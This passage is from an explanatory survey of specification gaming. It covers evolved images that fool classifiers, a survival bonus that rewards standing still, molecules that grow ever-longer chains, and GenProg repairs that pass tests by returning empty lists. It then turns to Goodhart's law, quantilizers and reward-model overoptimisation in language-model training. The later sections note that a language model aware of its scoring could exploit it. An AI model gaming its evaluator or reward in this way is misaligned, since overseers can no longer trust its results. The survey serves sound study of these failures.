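One countermeasure is to alter the image slightly before each evaluation. A pattern that fools a model only when every pixel is in the right place should then lose its advantage. Fernando, Eslami and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders*, found that evolving individual pixels to match a phrase produced images that scored highly but looked nothing like the subject. They limited the problem by applying a random change of perspective at every evaluation, and then did the same with all their other encodings. They give no figures for its effect.

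Random changes also make the score vary between evaluations, so a poor image can occasionally score well by chance. If the program keeps that score, elitism could preserve the image for many generations. Fernando and colleagues rescored both candidates in each tournament, which makes an image unlikely to survive for long because of one lucky score.

Tian and Ha (2021), in *Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity*, evolved pictures made of coloured triangles and used CLIP to score how well they matched a phrase. They averaged the score over several random crops to keep the picture from fitting CLIP too closely. They also drew the triangles over random noise, so the unpainted parts of the canvas varied between evaluations and the search could not rely on a plain background to raise the score.

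Their third measure was to cap each triangle's opacity at 0.1, so that triangles in front would not hide those behind. Ten overlapping triangles at this limit still let about 35 per cent of what lies behind them show through. The cap applies to the encoding, not the score, and prevents the search from covering the canvas with a few solid shapes. With 200 triangles, some pictures still came out badly, possibly because too many triangles overlapped. Tian and Ha recommend all three measures from practical experience and don't report how the pictures change when one is missing.

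The 2014 experiments suggest that using crops has limits. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the photograph classifier's confidence over ten crops and mirror images, but evolution still found static that scored at least 99 per cent. Their crops were in fixed positions, so evolution could fit an image to them, which is harder with random crops. A repeated pattern could still score well on random crops, because every part of it contains the same features.

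### More evaluators and retraining

Several evaluators together should be harder to fool if they make different mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with three classifiers of different designs, using their average confidence as fitness. After 4,000 generations, evolution still found images with an average confidence of at least 90 per cent for 231 of the 1,000 classes. An average that high requires at least 70 per cent from every classifier, so these images fooled all three. The median confidence was 65.2 per cent, compared with 88.11 per cent for a single classifier after 5,000 generations. The ensemble was therefore probably harder to fool, although the runs differed in length.

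The classifiers shared some mistakes even when the search had targeted only one of them. When images were evolved for one photograph classifier, a second with the same design but separate training gave them the same label 64.4 per cent of the time. Classifiers with different designs agreed about 20 per cent of the time. Evaluators with different designs and training data should therefore work better than several copies of one design. Taking the lowest of their scores instead of the average would be stricter, but an image that exploits a shared mistake would still pass.

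A designer can also retrain the evaluator on the worthless images that evolution finds. Nguyen and colleagues did this with the digit classifier for 15 rounds, putting the images into a new class. By the end, this class made up a quarter of the training data, but evolution still found new images that reached 99.99 per cent confidence.

Retraining worked much better for the photograph classifier. Adding 9,000 evolved images reduced the median confidence in a new search from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. This was about seven times as many images as in an ordinary class, but smaller numbers did not prevent the problem.

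However, the retrained classifier had partly learned to recognise the encoding instead of worthless images. When the researchers showed it 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, made with the same type of network, it put 45 of them into the new class. In a search for good pictures, such an evaluator would reject many of them along with the failures. A designer who retrains an evaluator should therefore include good images from the same encoding in the training data.

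### Keeping the search among ordinary images

If an evaluator is unreliable on unfamiliar images, a designer can try to keep the search away from them. Nguyen and colleagues proposed estimating how probable an image is and trusting the classifier less when that probability is low. They did not test the idea because the generative models of 2014 could not estimate these probabilities well enough for large photographs. Restricting the search to an image generator's outputs has a similar purpose, since almost everything the generator produces should resemble its training data.

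But a search can also push a generator outside its usual range. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Eliopoulos and colleagues, 2025) evolved the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. This noise is a long list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The norm of such a list (the square root of the sum of the squares) varies little. For 16,384 numbers, it is about 128 and rarely differs from that by more than 2. If repeated changes move the norm far from this value, the image quality drops.

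Jajal and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. One is to evolve a rotation of the starting noise instead of the noise itself, because a rotation leaves the length unchanged. The other is to use only crossover that swaps numbers between parents and mutation that rearranges them. But the right length isn't enough. A list of 16,384 ones also has a length of 128, but it contains no randomness and would be a very unusual starting point for the model.

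The researchers report scores 3 to 35 per cent higher than those of competing methods on ImageReward, a model trained on human comparisons of images. Since the search selected for this score, the increase isn't independent evidence that people would prefer the images. The researchers also found that their genetic algorithms could lose diversity and perform poorly over longer runs.

Even a generator that stays within its normal range can produce dull pictures. Hall and Yaman's automatic search ended in blurred images, while their human-guided search, which used the same generator, crossover and mutation, ended in sharper and more varied ones. The main difference was the source of the fitness scores, so the learned aesthetic score is the most likely cause of the blur. The generator kept the search from ending in noise, but it could not correct how the evaluator ranked the images it produced.

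## Does the same failure occur outside image evolution?

Searches over robot bodies, walking controllers, molecules and computer programs have produced degenerate solutions. Some arose from how the fitness terms added up, as noise and blank images do in image evolution. Others came from a single faulty measurement, which no choice of weights would have corrected.

### Creatures, brakes and carbon

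In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published 32 first-hand stories of unexpected results from evolutionary search. They picked the best from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often it does.

Most stories about badly chosen fitness functions involve only one measure. Peter Krcah, for example, wanted simulated creatures that could jump. He first set fitness to the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then changed fitness to how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures scored nearly ten times better than before, but they weren't jumping. Each had a heavy head on a long pole and kicked the foot of the pole into the air as it toppled over.

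A cap on the score would not have fixed this. Krcah's ordinary creatures jumped about 7 cm, so with a cap at that height, a short pole that toppled over would have tied with a good jumper. Sims had a similar problem in 1994, when rewarding creatures for their average speed over the ground produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. He solved it by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

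Robert Feldt's 1997 search comes closer to a multi-term fitness function. He evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft after they land on a carrier, and a good score required low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, but they applied so much force that its value became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as no stress.

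Having several terms gave no protection because they all depended on the same force calculation. One error gave them all perfect scores, so multiplying them or taking the worst score would have given the same result. A lower limit on the force, based on physics, might have caught the error. Stopping an aircraft of mass m from speed v within a distance d takes an average force of mv²/2d. For 20,000 kg at 60 metres per second over 100 metres, that is 360,000 newtons, so a reading of zero is impossible.

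William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists' energy model served as the fitness function, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists changed the model to rule this out, the next search found another very low-energy arrangement, which broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

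The collection also includes a multi-term search that worked. Peter Bentley evolved tables with separate rewards for a flat upper surface, staying upright under a load, and low weight. Several of the designs were usable, and one table he had built remained in use for nearly two decades. A thin board lying on the floor would do well on all three terms, so Bentley's system presumably had another requirement, such as a minimum height.

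### Standing still for a reward

Researchers often test learning methods on simulated bodies that have to walk. The total reward for one attempt is roughly

R = Σ (vₜ + b − cₜ)

where vₜ is a reward for forward speed at step t, b is a fixed bonus for not having fallen over and cₜ is a small cost for using the joints. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, found that this bonus could keep a search from learning to walk. Their method is a close relative of evolutionary search. It changes the controller's numbers in a random direction and in the opposite direction, compares the rewards and moves towards the better result.

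In the humanoid task, b is 5 and an attempt lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a body that stands still throughout earns almost 5,000. Random changes to its controller will often make it fall early and lose most of the bonus, so selection tends to favor standing still. The table shows this effect with invented controllers, ignoring the penalty for using the joints.

| Controller | Steps before falling | Speed reward per step | Total with bonus | Total without bonus | Total with bonus capped at 500 |
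|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Lunges forward and falls | 100 | 3 | 800 | 300 | 800 |
| Walks slowly | 1,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Walks fast | 1,000 | 6.5 | 11,500 | 6,500 | 7,000 |

With the full bonus, standing still scores far higher than lunging, even though a lunge may be a step toward walking. Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training, which makes lunging score higher. The last column suggests that capping the bonus could do the same while still rewarding the body for staying up during the first 100 steps, but they did not try this.

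Standing still scores lower under this formula than the best humanoid controllers that Mania and colleagues trained, which averaged more than 11,500 with the bonus included. Mania and colleagues describe standing still as a probable local optimum, which makes this a case of premature convergence as well as of a poor formula. The black square in the image searches, by contrast, was close to the true optimum of its formula.

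The bonus also distorted comparisons between methods. Researchers often count how many attempts a method needs to reach a given reward, and earlier studies of the humanoid had used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280. A body that stands still easily passes the lower threshold and comes within about 6 per cent of the higher one. Mania and colleagues used 6,000. They kept the standard reward, including the bonus, for evaluating finished controllers so that their results could be compared with those of other studies.

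They suspected the bonus was meant to help controllers that act partly at random, since these move constantly and rarely get stuck standing still. The bonus may also prevent the opposite failure, where a controller whose joint penalties exceed its speed reward could raise its total by falling over immediately and ending the attempt.

Even after the bonus was removed, some humanoids in 100 runs from different random starting points hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. These gaits appeared in runs that trained slowly. The reward has no term for how a body should move, so it doesn't favor an ordinary walk over these gaits at the same speed. They might be acceptable if the only goal is to cover ground, but a designer who wanted natural walking would need another term.

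### Molecules that grow longer

LogP measures how a compound divides between octanol, an oily alcohol, and water. It is the logarithm of the compound's concentration in octanol divided by its concentration in water, so each extra unit means a tenfold higher ratio. According to *MolPILE* (2025), biologically active compounds usually have values between about 0 and 5, because compounds with very high values dissolve poorly in water and those with very low values have difficulty crossing cell membranes.

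Many studies of automated molecule design have nevertheless tried to make a version of logP as high as possible. Jensen (2019), in *A graph-based genetic algorithm and generative model/Monte Carlo tree search*, gives the usual formula for penalised logP:

J(m) = logP(m) − SA(m) − RingPenalty(m)

SA estimates how difficult the molecule m is to make, usually on a scale from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard). The ring penalty is the number of atoms by which a ring exceeds six. Jensen rescaled each term to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over a set of known molecules. He also warned that larger molecules can make the score arbitrarily high, and he limited his own to an average of about 39 non-hydrogen atoms.

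*EvoMol* (Leguy, Cauchy and colleagues, 2020) explains how the search exploits this formula by growing long carbon chains. The standard software estimates logP by adding a fixed contribution for each atom. A carbon atom in a simple chain adds 0.144, and its hydrogens add more. Lengthening a chain by 100 carbons therefore adds at least 14.4 to logP, while the SA penalty can rise by no more than 9 on its original scale, and rises far less in practice because plain chains are easy to make. The ring penalty doesn't apply because a chain has no rings. A long chain therefore does well on all three terms, much as mirrored noise did on entropy and symmetry. If the penalties had larger weights, the chain would only need to be longer to win.

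Leguy and colleagues evolved molecules by adding, removing and changing atoms and bonds, starting from methane, which has a single carbon atom. They allowed up to 38 non-hydrogen atoms per molecule and tried several fitness functions.

| Fitness function | Best molecules |
|---|---|
| Penalised logP, with carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine | Long carbon chains |
| Penalised logP, with phosphorus, sulphur, chlorine and bromine as well | Complex molecules resembling detergents |
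| Ease of synthesis alone | Small, simple hydrocarbons |
| QED, a combined score for drug-likeness | Unrealistic mixtures with "a little bit of everything" |

Like blank images, the small hydrocarbons are extremely easy to make and of little interest as new designs. The long chains took almost no searching to find. With the four lighter elements, a search that kept only one molecule at a time needed about 400 evaluations on average to reach the same top score as a population of 1,000.

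With the heavier elements, the best penalised scores averaged 18.06 before rescaling. SA is at least 1, so the logP of these molecules must have averaged at least 19. *MolPILE* advises treating values around 20 as artefacts of the calculation. The search had therefore reached values where the logP estimate means little, as an image search does when it exploits a learned evaluator. *Graph Convolutional Policy Network for Goal-Directed Molecular Graph Generation* (2018) had already warned that an optimiser would exploit regions where such estimates are unreliable.

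### Limits, targets and filters for molecules

The most common fix is a limit on size, which has a large effect on the score. *Molecule Design by Latent Prompt Transformer* (2024) lists a best penalised logP of 7.98 for a method that limited molecule length and 45.0 for one that did not. The methods differ in other ways, but *Navigating Chemical Space with Latent Flows* (2024) confirms that both calculated the score the same way. Not all methods do, since three versions of the calculation are in wide use.

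A size limit does not change what the formula rewards. *TRACE* (Muthyala, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) allowed at most 60 non-hydrogen atoms and compared two methods that use a statistical model to choose which molecules to evaluate. The best molecules averaged 59.8 atoms with one method and 59.2 with the other, and the higher-scoring method again produced long, oily chains. The search had moved to the size limit, just as populations of program trees moved to the minimum depth that Badran and Rockett set. For this reason, Muthyala and colleagues kept penalised logP out of their main comparison and reported it only as a diagnostic.

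*VGAE-MCTS* (2023) takes another approach, bounding the score by passing penalised logP through a sigmoid. As with a classifier's confidence, this reduces the longer chain's advantage, but the longer chain would still win tournament selection against a shorter one.

*Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation* (2024) goes further and aims for a penalised logP between 2 and 4 instead of maximising it, so a chain that scores 18 is off target. This removes the reward for endless growth, but Leguy and colleagues point out that a huge number of molecules can meet such a target. Many will be useless for other reasons, just as a plain grey canvas can meet a target for average brightness.

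A search can still produce unrealistic molecules when its score is bounded. The drug-likeness score QED runs from 0 to 1, combines several properties and favours a medium logP, so it does not reward an endless chain. Yet the search still produced molecules that Leguy and colleagues considered unrealistic, because the molecules had a few features typical of drugs but did not make sense as a whole.

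A more specific target failed in a similar way. One task in GuacaMol, a set of standard tests for molecule design, asks for a molecule similar to the drug perindopril but with two aromatic rings, which are a stable kind of ring. The best solution from Leguy and colleagues contained a peculiar pair of small fused rings made of nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus, which the software counted as two aromatic rings. They also drew the obvious answer, perindopril with its own rings replaced by ordinary aromatic ones, and it scored lower on similarity. The similarity measure compares small fragments of the two molecules, and the ordinary rings added more fragments that perindopril lacks than the strange rings did. The targets were reasonable, but the software measured similarity and identified aromatic rings differently from a chemist.

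Multiplying terms also caused the difficulty described earlier for images. Another GuacaMol task takes the geometric mean of several scores, one of which is 1 if the molecule contains a certain complex structure and 0 otherwise. Searches that started from methane scored zero throughout, because molecules with only part of the structure also scored zero. Searches that started from the best 100 molecules in a database averaged about 0.998.

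Leguy and colleagues also tried a hard constraint. GuacaMol includes a filter for fragments that medicinal chemists avoid, and only 34 per cent of the molecules from their usual runs passed it, compared with 77 per cent of the database. On a task where the goal was to find molecules unlike a known drug, none passed. When the program rejected every failing molecule during the search, the average score on that task was 0.897, compared with 0.915 to 0.946 in their other runs. The filter therefore lowered the score only slightly, but passing it did not ensure that chemists could make the molecules.

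The evaluator can also be a trained model, as in the previous section. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) highlight failures that the usual performance measures miss. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of their study, they trained classifiers to predict whether a molecule acts on a given protein and used one to guide three search methods, including Jensen's genetic algorithm. The guiding classifier's scores rose faster than those of a second classifier trained on the same data, and the gap was larger for a third trained on different data.

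Many high-scoring molecules contained parts that were reactive or practically impossible to make. The gap between the scores may be partly due to weak classifiers that would also disagree about ordinary molecules, but such classifiers would still be poor guides for a search.

A similar failure occurs in molecular design. *Directly optimizing for synthesizability in generative molecular design using retrosynthesis models* (2025) optimised only a docking score, which estimates how well a molecule fits a protein, and got heavy, oily molecules with good scores but poor drug-likeness.

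### Programs that pass their tests

The same failure has occurred in software repair. GenProg, which appears in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, evolves repairs by changing a faulty program at random and scoring each version by the number of tests it passes. In one experiment, it had to repair a program that sorted numbers. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and the search found a version that passed by always returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

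In another GenProg project, the fitness function combined the tests with a limit on processor time, which was meant to stop programs from running forever. Some candidates slept forever and stayed within the limit, because a sleeping program uses no processor time. The researchers wanted to limit how long a program ran, and processor time was only a proxy for that. According to Lehman and colleagues, better fitness functions or bans on certain behaviours eventually produced properly repaired programs in all these projects.

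Newer systems use large language models to write the changes. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2026) describes a system from Sakana AI that keeps an archive of programs, picks some as parents and uses a language model to edit or combine them. A fitness function written for the task scores each new program, and the system rejects programs that are too similar to existing ones. This protects diversity, but a program that exploits a flaw in the fitness function in a new way can still count as novel.

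One of their tasks shows how much can depend on the evaluator. The program has to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. If the evaluator did not check for overlap, the best answer would be 26 copies of the largest circle that fits in the square, all in the same place, with radii totaling 13. This would be the same failure as putting all the carbon atoms at one point. With the check, ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598, slightly above the 2.63586 from AlphaEvolve, a similar system that Google DeepMind released in 2025.

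The difference between those two results is about 0.00012. Evaluators usually tolerate tiny overlaps because computers round their calculations. If an evaluator allowed every circle a radius 0.000005 too large, the total could rise by 0.00013, which is more than the improvement. A record this narrow is therefore weak evidence of a better solution unless both results pass an equally strict check.

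Speed is another risky target, because a program that stops immediately without an answer is faster than one that solves the problem. An evaluator for speed therefore has to reject wrong answers before it compares times. Lange and colleagues report that a team in the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest used ShinkaEvolve to speed up part of its program for mapping an unknown maze. After 320 trials, the time for large problems fell from 127 seconds to 13. The team won the contest, which provided an outside check on the whole entry, but the win does not show how much ShinkaEvolve contributed.

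For another task, the system evolved a formula used in training language models, which Lange and colleagues then tested in a much larger training run and on seven benchmarks. They also checked that programs evolved for mathematics problems worked on problems from other years and with other language models. These checks are useful because a program that had only exploited details of the original evaluator would probably do worse on them.

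This account comes from a prize entry, which lists successes and describes no programs that satisfied an evaluator without doing the task, so it doesn't show how often such programs appeared. The older GenProg cases show that they can appear, and tests can still be incomplete even when a language model that can write working code generates the programs.

### Where a bound was enough

The survival bonus is the clearest case where changing a term's weight was enough to remove the degenerate solution. The simulator correctly recorded that the body was upright, but the reward for being upright was too large compared with the reward for learning to walk. Aiming for a range of logP addresses the same kind of problem, since an affinity for oil is useful only in moderation. A size limit on molecules was less successful because the formula still rewarded the longest chain the limit allowed.

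The brake, the sorting program and the molecule resembling perindopril needed better evaluators, because each received a score that a good solution could also receive. An empty list passed the same tests as a correctly sorted list, and no limit on scores can separate candidates with equal scores. Checking that the output contains the same numbers as the input would separate the two lists.

Such repairs depend on someone noticing what is wrong. Krcah saw the problem with his second measure only when he watched the creatures move, because the scores looked like a great success. Feldt became suspicious because the search had solved a difficult problem too quickly. In Punch's project, fixing one error in the energy model exposed another, and the physicists gave up before anyone knew how many errors remained.

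## How is this failure related to Goodhart's law?

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical patterns usually break down when people try to use them for control. The better-known version, that turning a measure into a target spoils it as a measure, comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audits of British universities. The psychologist Donald Campbell may have been first, since versions of his law date to 1969. Campbell's law holds that the more people base social decisions on a number, the more they corrupt it and the more it distorts whatever it was meant to monitor. He wrote that achievement tests can show fairly well what pupils have learned, but lose this value once the scores become the goal of teaching.

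Goodhart and Campbell were writing about people, who, unlike evolved images, can find out what the measure is and change their behaviour. As Goodhart worded it, the law also applies only to a regularity that existed before anyone tried to use it. File size meets this condition, because it tracks people's judgements of complexity on ordinary pictures. Birkhoff's ratio of order to complexity may not meet it, because he never tested the formula, and if it never tracked preference, there was no correlation to break down.

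### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the regressional variant, selecting for a proxy also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal. Their simple model is M = G + noise, where M is the proxy, G is the goal and the noise is normally distributed. If G and the noise both have a mean of zero and the same spread, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. The scores overstate quality, but the higher-scoring candidate is still the better choice. Any imperfect proxy has this problem, and it may explain why the vision-language model and the artist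 agreed on so few of the best line drawings. It cannot explain why the winner of a search is worse than an ordinary picture. An online critique, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this variant doesn't resemble what the original law was about.

The extremal variant of Goodhart's law best describes the noise and blank images. Selection moves the candidates into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen when a designer learns the relationship from too narrow a range. Suppose that viewers' liking for a picture of complexity c is 10c − c², and a designer has tested only pictures with complexities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Liking rises from 0 to 9, 16 and 21, and a straight line fitted to these points predicts 71 at a complexity of 10, where the true value is 0.

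The other cause is a measure that means something different in another region. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The bell-curve measure failed similarly on the black square until the variance floor corrected it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, and says extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

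The term "extremal" can mislead, because an unfamiliar kind of image can have an ordinary score. In the four-image example, noise with 64 grey levels has the same entropy as the ordinary picture. A bound that keeps a search away from extreme scores is therefore not enough to keep it among familiar images.

In the causal variant, someone intervenes on the system and breaks the link between proxy and goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a model trained to judge answers may learn to reward length, and selecting by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. The bell curve of gradients in paintings may be a similar case. A painter's decisions produce both the curve and the qualities people admire, while a search can produce the curve without those qualities.

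Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution only as a form of selection pressure, which would place it under the first two variants. But the causal variant also partly fits, because mutation creates images that did not exist before. For example, inserting a noise generator into an expression enlarges the image file without adding anything a viewer would call detail.

The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law doesn't fit this failure because it requires an agent with goals of its own, like the people in the story who bred cobras because colonial officials paid for dead ones. Campbell's law falls under this variant. Random mutation has no goals, and neither does an image that fools a classifier. A search that uses a capable language model to write its candidates could be an exception if the model had information about how the scoring worked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* states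 that adversarial effects were not expected in its experiments, because the models of the time were too weak, and warns against extrapolating its results to stronger models.

### Optimising only part of what matters

These variants treat the proxy as a single number. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that includes some of the things a person cares about and omits others, as a fitness function does when its designer leaves out a term.

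In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and the person's utility rises with every one of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all rise indefinitely, and each has a lowest possible value. The optimiser receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others. Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every ignored attribute will be at its lowest value. Otherwise, the optimiser could still raise its score by lowering an ignored attribute and spending the freed resources on one in the proxy, so it would not have settled.

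Their example is a content recommendation system. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The table applies this limit to an invented starting state and adds two outcomes with a cap of 5 on each term in the proxy.

| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
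|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Proxy maximised | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Capped, remaining resources kept in use | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Capped, remaining resources wasted | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Maximising the proxy sacrifices diversity and well-being completely and leaves the designer worse off than at the start. With the caps, the optimiser gains nothing by taking more than half of the resources, and utility can reach its maximum of 20. But the caps don't protect the ignored attributes. The last row has the same proxy score as the row above it but half the utility.

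Their second theorem gives conditions under which the loss of utility has no limit. The set of feasible states above any given level of utility must be compact, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. At least one ignored attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, regardless of the optimisation method.

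The first theorem fits the complexity runs by Machado and colleagues quite well, since most of those runs lost the colour that the measure ignored. It fits noise less well. The model assumes that more of each attribute is always better, but viewers may dislike an image because it is too complex. The model also assumes that raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. In the four-image example, mirrored noise and a smooth gradient both had the highest possible score, so the search did not have to give up smoothness to reach it. Unlimited loss has no obvious counterpart either, since an image can hardly have negative value.

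Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the optimiser could hold all the ignored attributes constant, every gain on a suitable proxy would be a real gain, but this is hard when nobody has listed those attributes. A person can instead revise the proxy at regular intervals. They prove that this produces steady improvement if the optimiser changes the world slowly enough between revisions, wastes no resources, and always works on the attributes that currently offer the most utility for the resources they use. If it may waste resources, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. The result on regular revision gives some theoretical support to letting users change the targets during a run, and to the warning in *Partially Interactive Evolutionary Artists* that users must intervene often.

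### When strong selection finds errors

Even a proxy that leaves nothing out can contain random error. We can write a candidate's score as

U = V + X

where V is its true value to the designer and X is the error. The result of strong selection then depends on how often very large errors occur. An error has a light tail if large values become rare at least exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution, and a heavy tail if they become rare more slowly.

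In a small example comparing the two kinds of error, one candidate in 10 has a true value of at least 1, one in 100 has at least 2, and so on. The light-tailed error has the same distribution. The heavy-tailed error is at least x with probability 1/(x + 1)², so it is 9 or more for one candidate in 100 and 99 or more for one in 10,000. Value and error are independent. The table gives the average true value of the candidates that reach each minimum score.

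| Minimum score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed error | 0.11 | 0.58 | 1.08 | 2.07 | 5.06 | 10.06 |
| Heavy-tailed error | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

With the light-tailed error, about half of any high score is true value, so stricter selection keeps finding better candidates. With the heavy-tailed error, mild selection triples the average value, but stricter selection loses nearly all of this gain. A score of 20 almost always comes from one very large error, and the candidates that reach it are hardly better than random ones.

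Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. As the minimum score rises without limit, the average value of the selected candidates returns to the average of all candidates if three conditions hold:

- value and error are independent, and value has a finite average
- the error is subexponential, a slightly stricter condition than having a heavy tail
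- the tail of the value is sufficiently lighter than the tail of the error.

If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, and value has no upper limit, the average value instead grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the same kind of sum. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect, but when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

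Independence between error and value is the condition that image evolution most clearly violates, and without it even a normally distributed error can mislead a search. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where value follows a standard normal distribution and only mediocre candidates, those with values between −1 and 1, have any error. Their error is normal with a variance of 4. A candidate with no error needs a value of 6 to score 6, which happens about once in a billion draws. Mediocre candidates reach that score more than once in a thousand draws, so they account for almost all of the top scores.

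The same applies to noise, which scores highly on entropy because it is random. Entropy also has a maximum, so its error has no heavy tail in the strict sense. The heavy-tail theorem more closely fits cases such as penalised logP, where a longer carbon chain can always score higher.

### What a cap does to the search

Capping the total score at T gives every candidate that would score T or more the same score. If the search then picks among them at random, their average value is the one in the table for a minimum score of T. With the heavy-tailed error, a cap at 1 keeps the average at 0.34 instead of letting it fall to 0.12. The same cap keeps the average at 0.58 with the light-tailed error, although stricter selection could have raised it to 10. A cap therefore limits how much an error can raise a candidate's score, but also removes the reward for exceptional quality. Kwa and colleagues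 give the example of a share-trading program, which would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses if its rewards were clipped.

Maximising can have unintended results when the goal leaves out something people care about. An alternative is to accept any option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. A related idea is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of options according to some starting distribution. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, presents it as a framework that tolerates errors in the goal.

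A quantilizer limits this risk by picking at random from the top-scoring tenth of options, so no option is more than ten times as likely to be picked as it would be from the full set. If one in 1,000 images in the full set is a degenerate solution that exploits the fitness function, at most one in 100 of the picked images will be, whereas a search for the highest score could pick a degenerate image every time.

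This guarantee doesn't hold for evolution, because evolution selects repeatedly. If each generation consists of copies of the better half of the previous one, a type of image can double its share every generation. After ten generations, its share can be up to 1,024 times as large, so the degenerate image that began as one in 1,000 can take over. A cap can stop this growth if ordinary pictures reach it too, since the degenerate image then has no further advantage. Mild selection also offers no protection if most random genotypes already produce noise or blank canvases.

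The cap also fails when degenerate solutions reach it more easily than good ones. Suppose that, of every 1,000 random candidates, one is a good picture that reaches the cap and 50 are noise that also reaches it. A search that picks at random among these 51 will choose the good picture about 2 per cent of the time. Lowering the cap would admit more of both, and raising it would help only if the good pictures could score higher than the noise. Bounding the entropy term in the four-image example did not solve this problem, because noise with 64 grey levels also earned the full reward.

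The limit has to apply to each candidate separately. Kwa and colleagues show that bounding only the average reward doesn't work in language-model training, because a few outputs with enormous errors can raise the average to the bound by themselves, which leaves no reason to improve the others.

### Bounded rewards in language-model training

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. This reward model then serves as a learned evaluator, and training adjusts the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. Most systems also subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

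*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* drew attention to the resulting failure in 2022. As Kwa and colleagues summarise it, the true quality of the answers begins to fall if training moves the model too far from its starting point. They prove that the penalty on this distance cannot always prevent the failure. If the starting model's rewards have a heavy tail, another model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. It only needs to give extremely high-scoring answers slightly more often. For example, if answers that score above 1,000 come up 1 per cent of the time, they contribute at least 10 to the average.

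Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models on random text, and one of them also on text written by a language model. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, and one set was ambiguous. The researchers suggest that overoptimisation occurs anyway because the errors depend on quality, as they do for noise in image evolution.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, changed the shape of the reward. They subtracted the reward of a reference answer and took the logarithm of a sigmoid:

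u = log σ(r − r₀)

Here r is the answer's reward, r₀ is the reference reward and σ is the sigmoid. The transformed reward rises almost in a straight line below the reference and flattens above it, with an upper limit of zero. Suppose the reward model gives one answer a 99 per cent chance of beating the reference and another a 99.9 per cent chance. With the raw rewards and a penalty weight of 1, training would multiply the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten. With the transformed rewards, the factor is only 1.01. The smaller factor seems more sensible, because a reward model probably can't tell such answers apart reliably.

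The transform also changes the effect of adding rewards. One answer has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness. Another has a 45 per cent chance on helpfulness and a 99 per cent chance on harmlessness. Their raw rewards have the same sum. Adding the transformed rewards amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the balanced answer and about 0.45 for the other. If the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, the product is the probability that an answer beats the reference on both.

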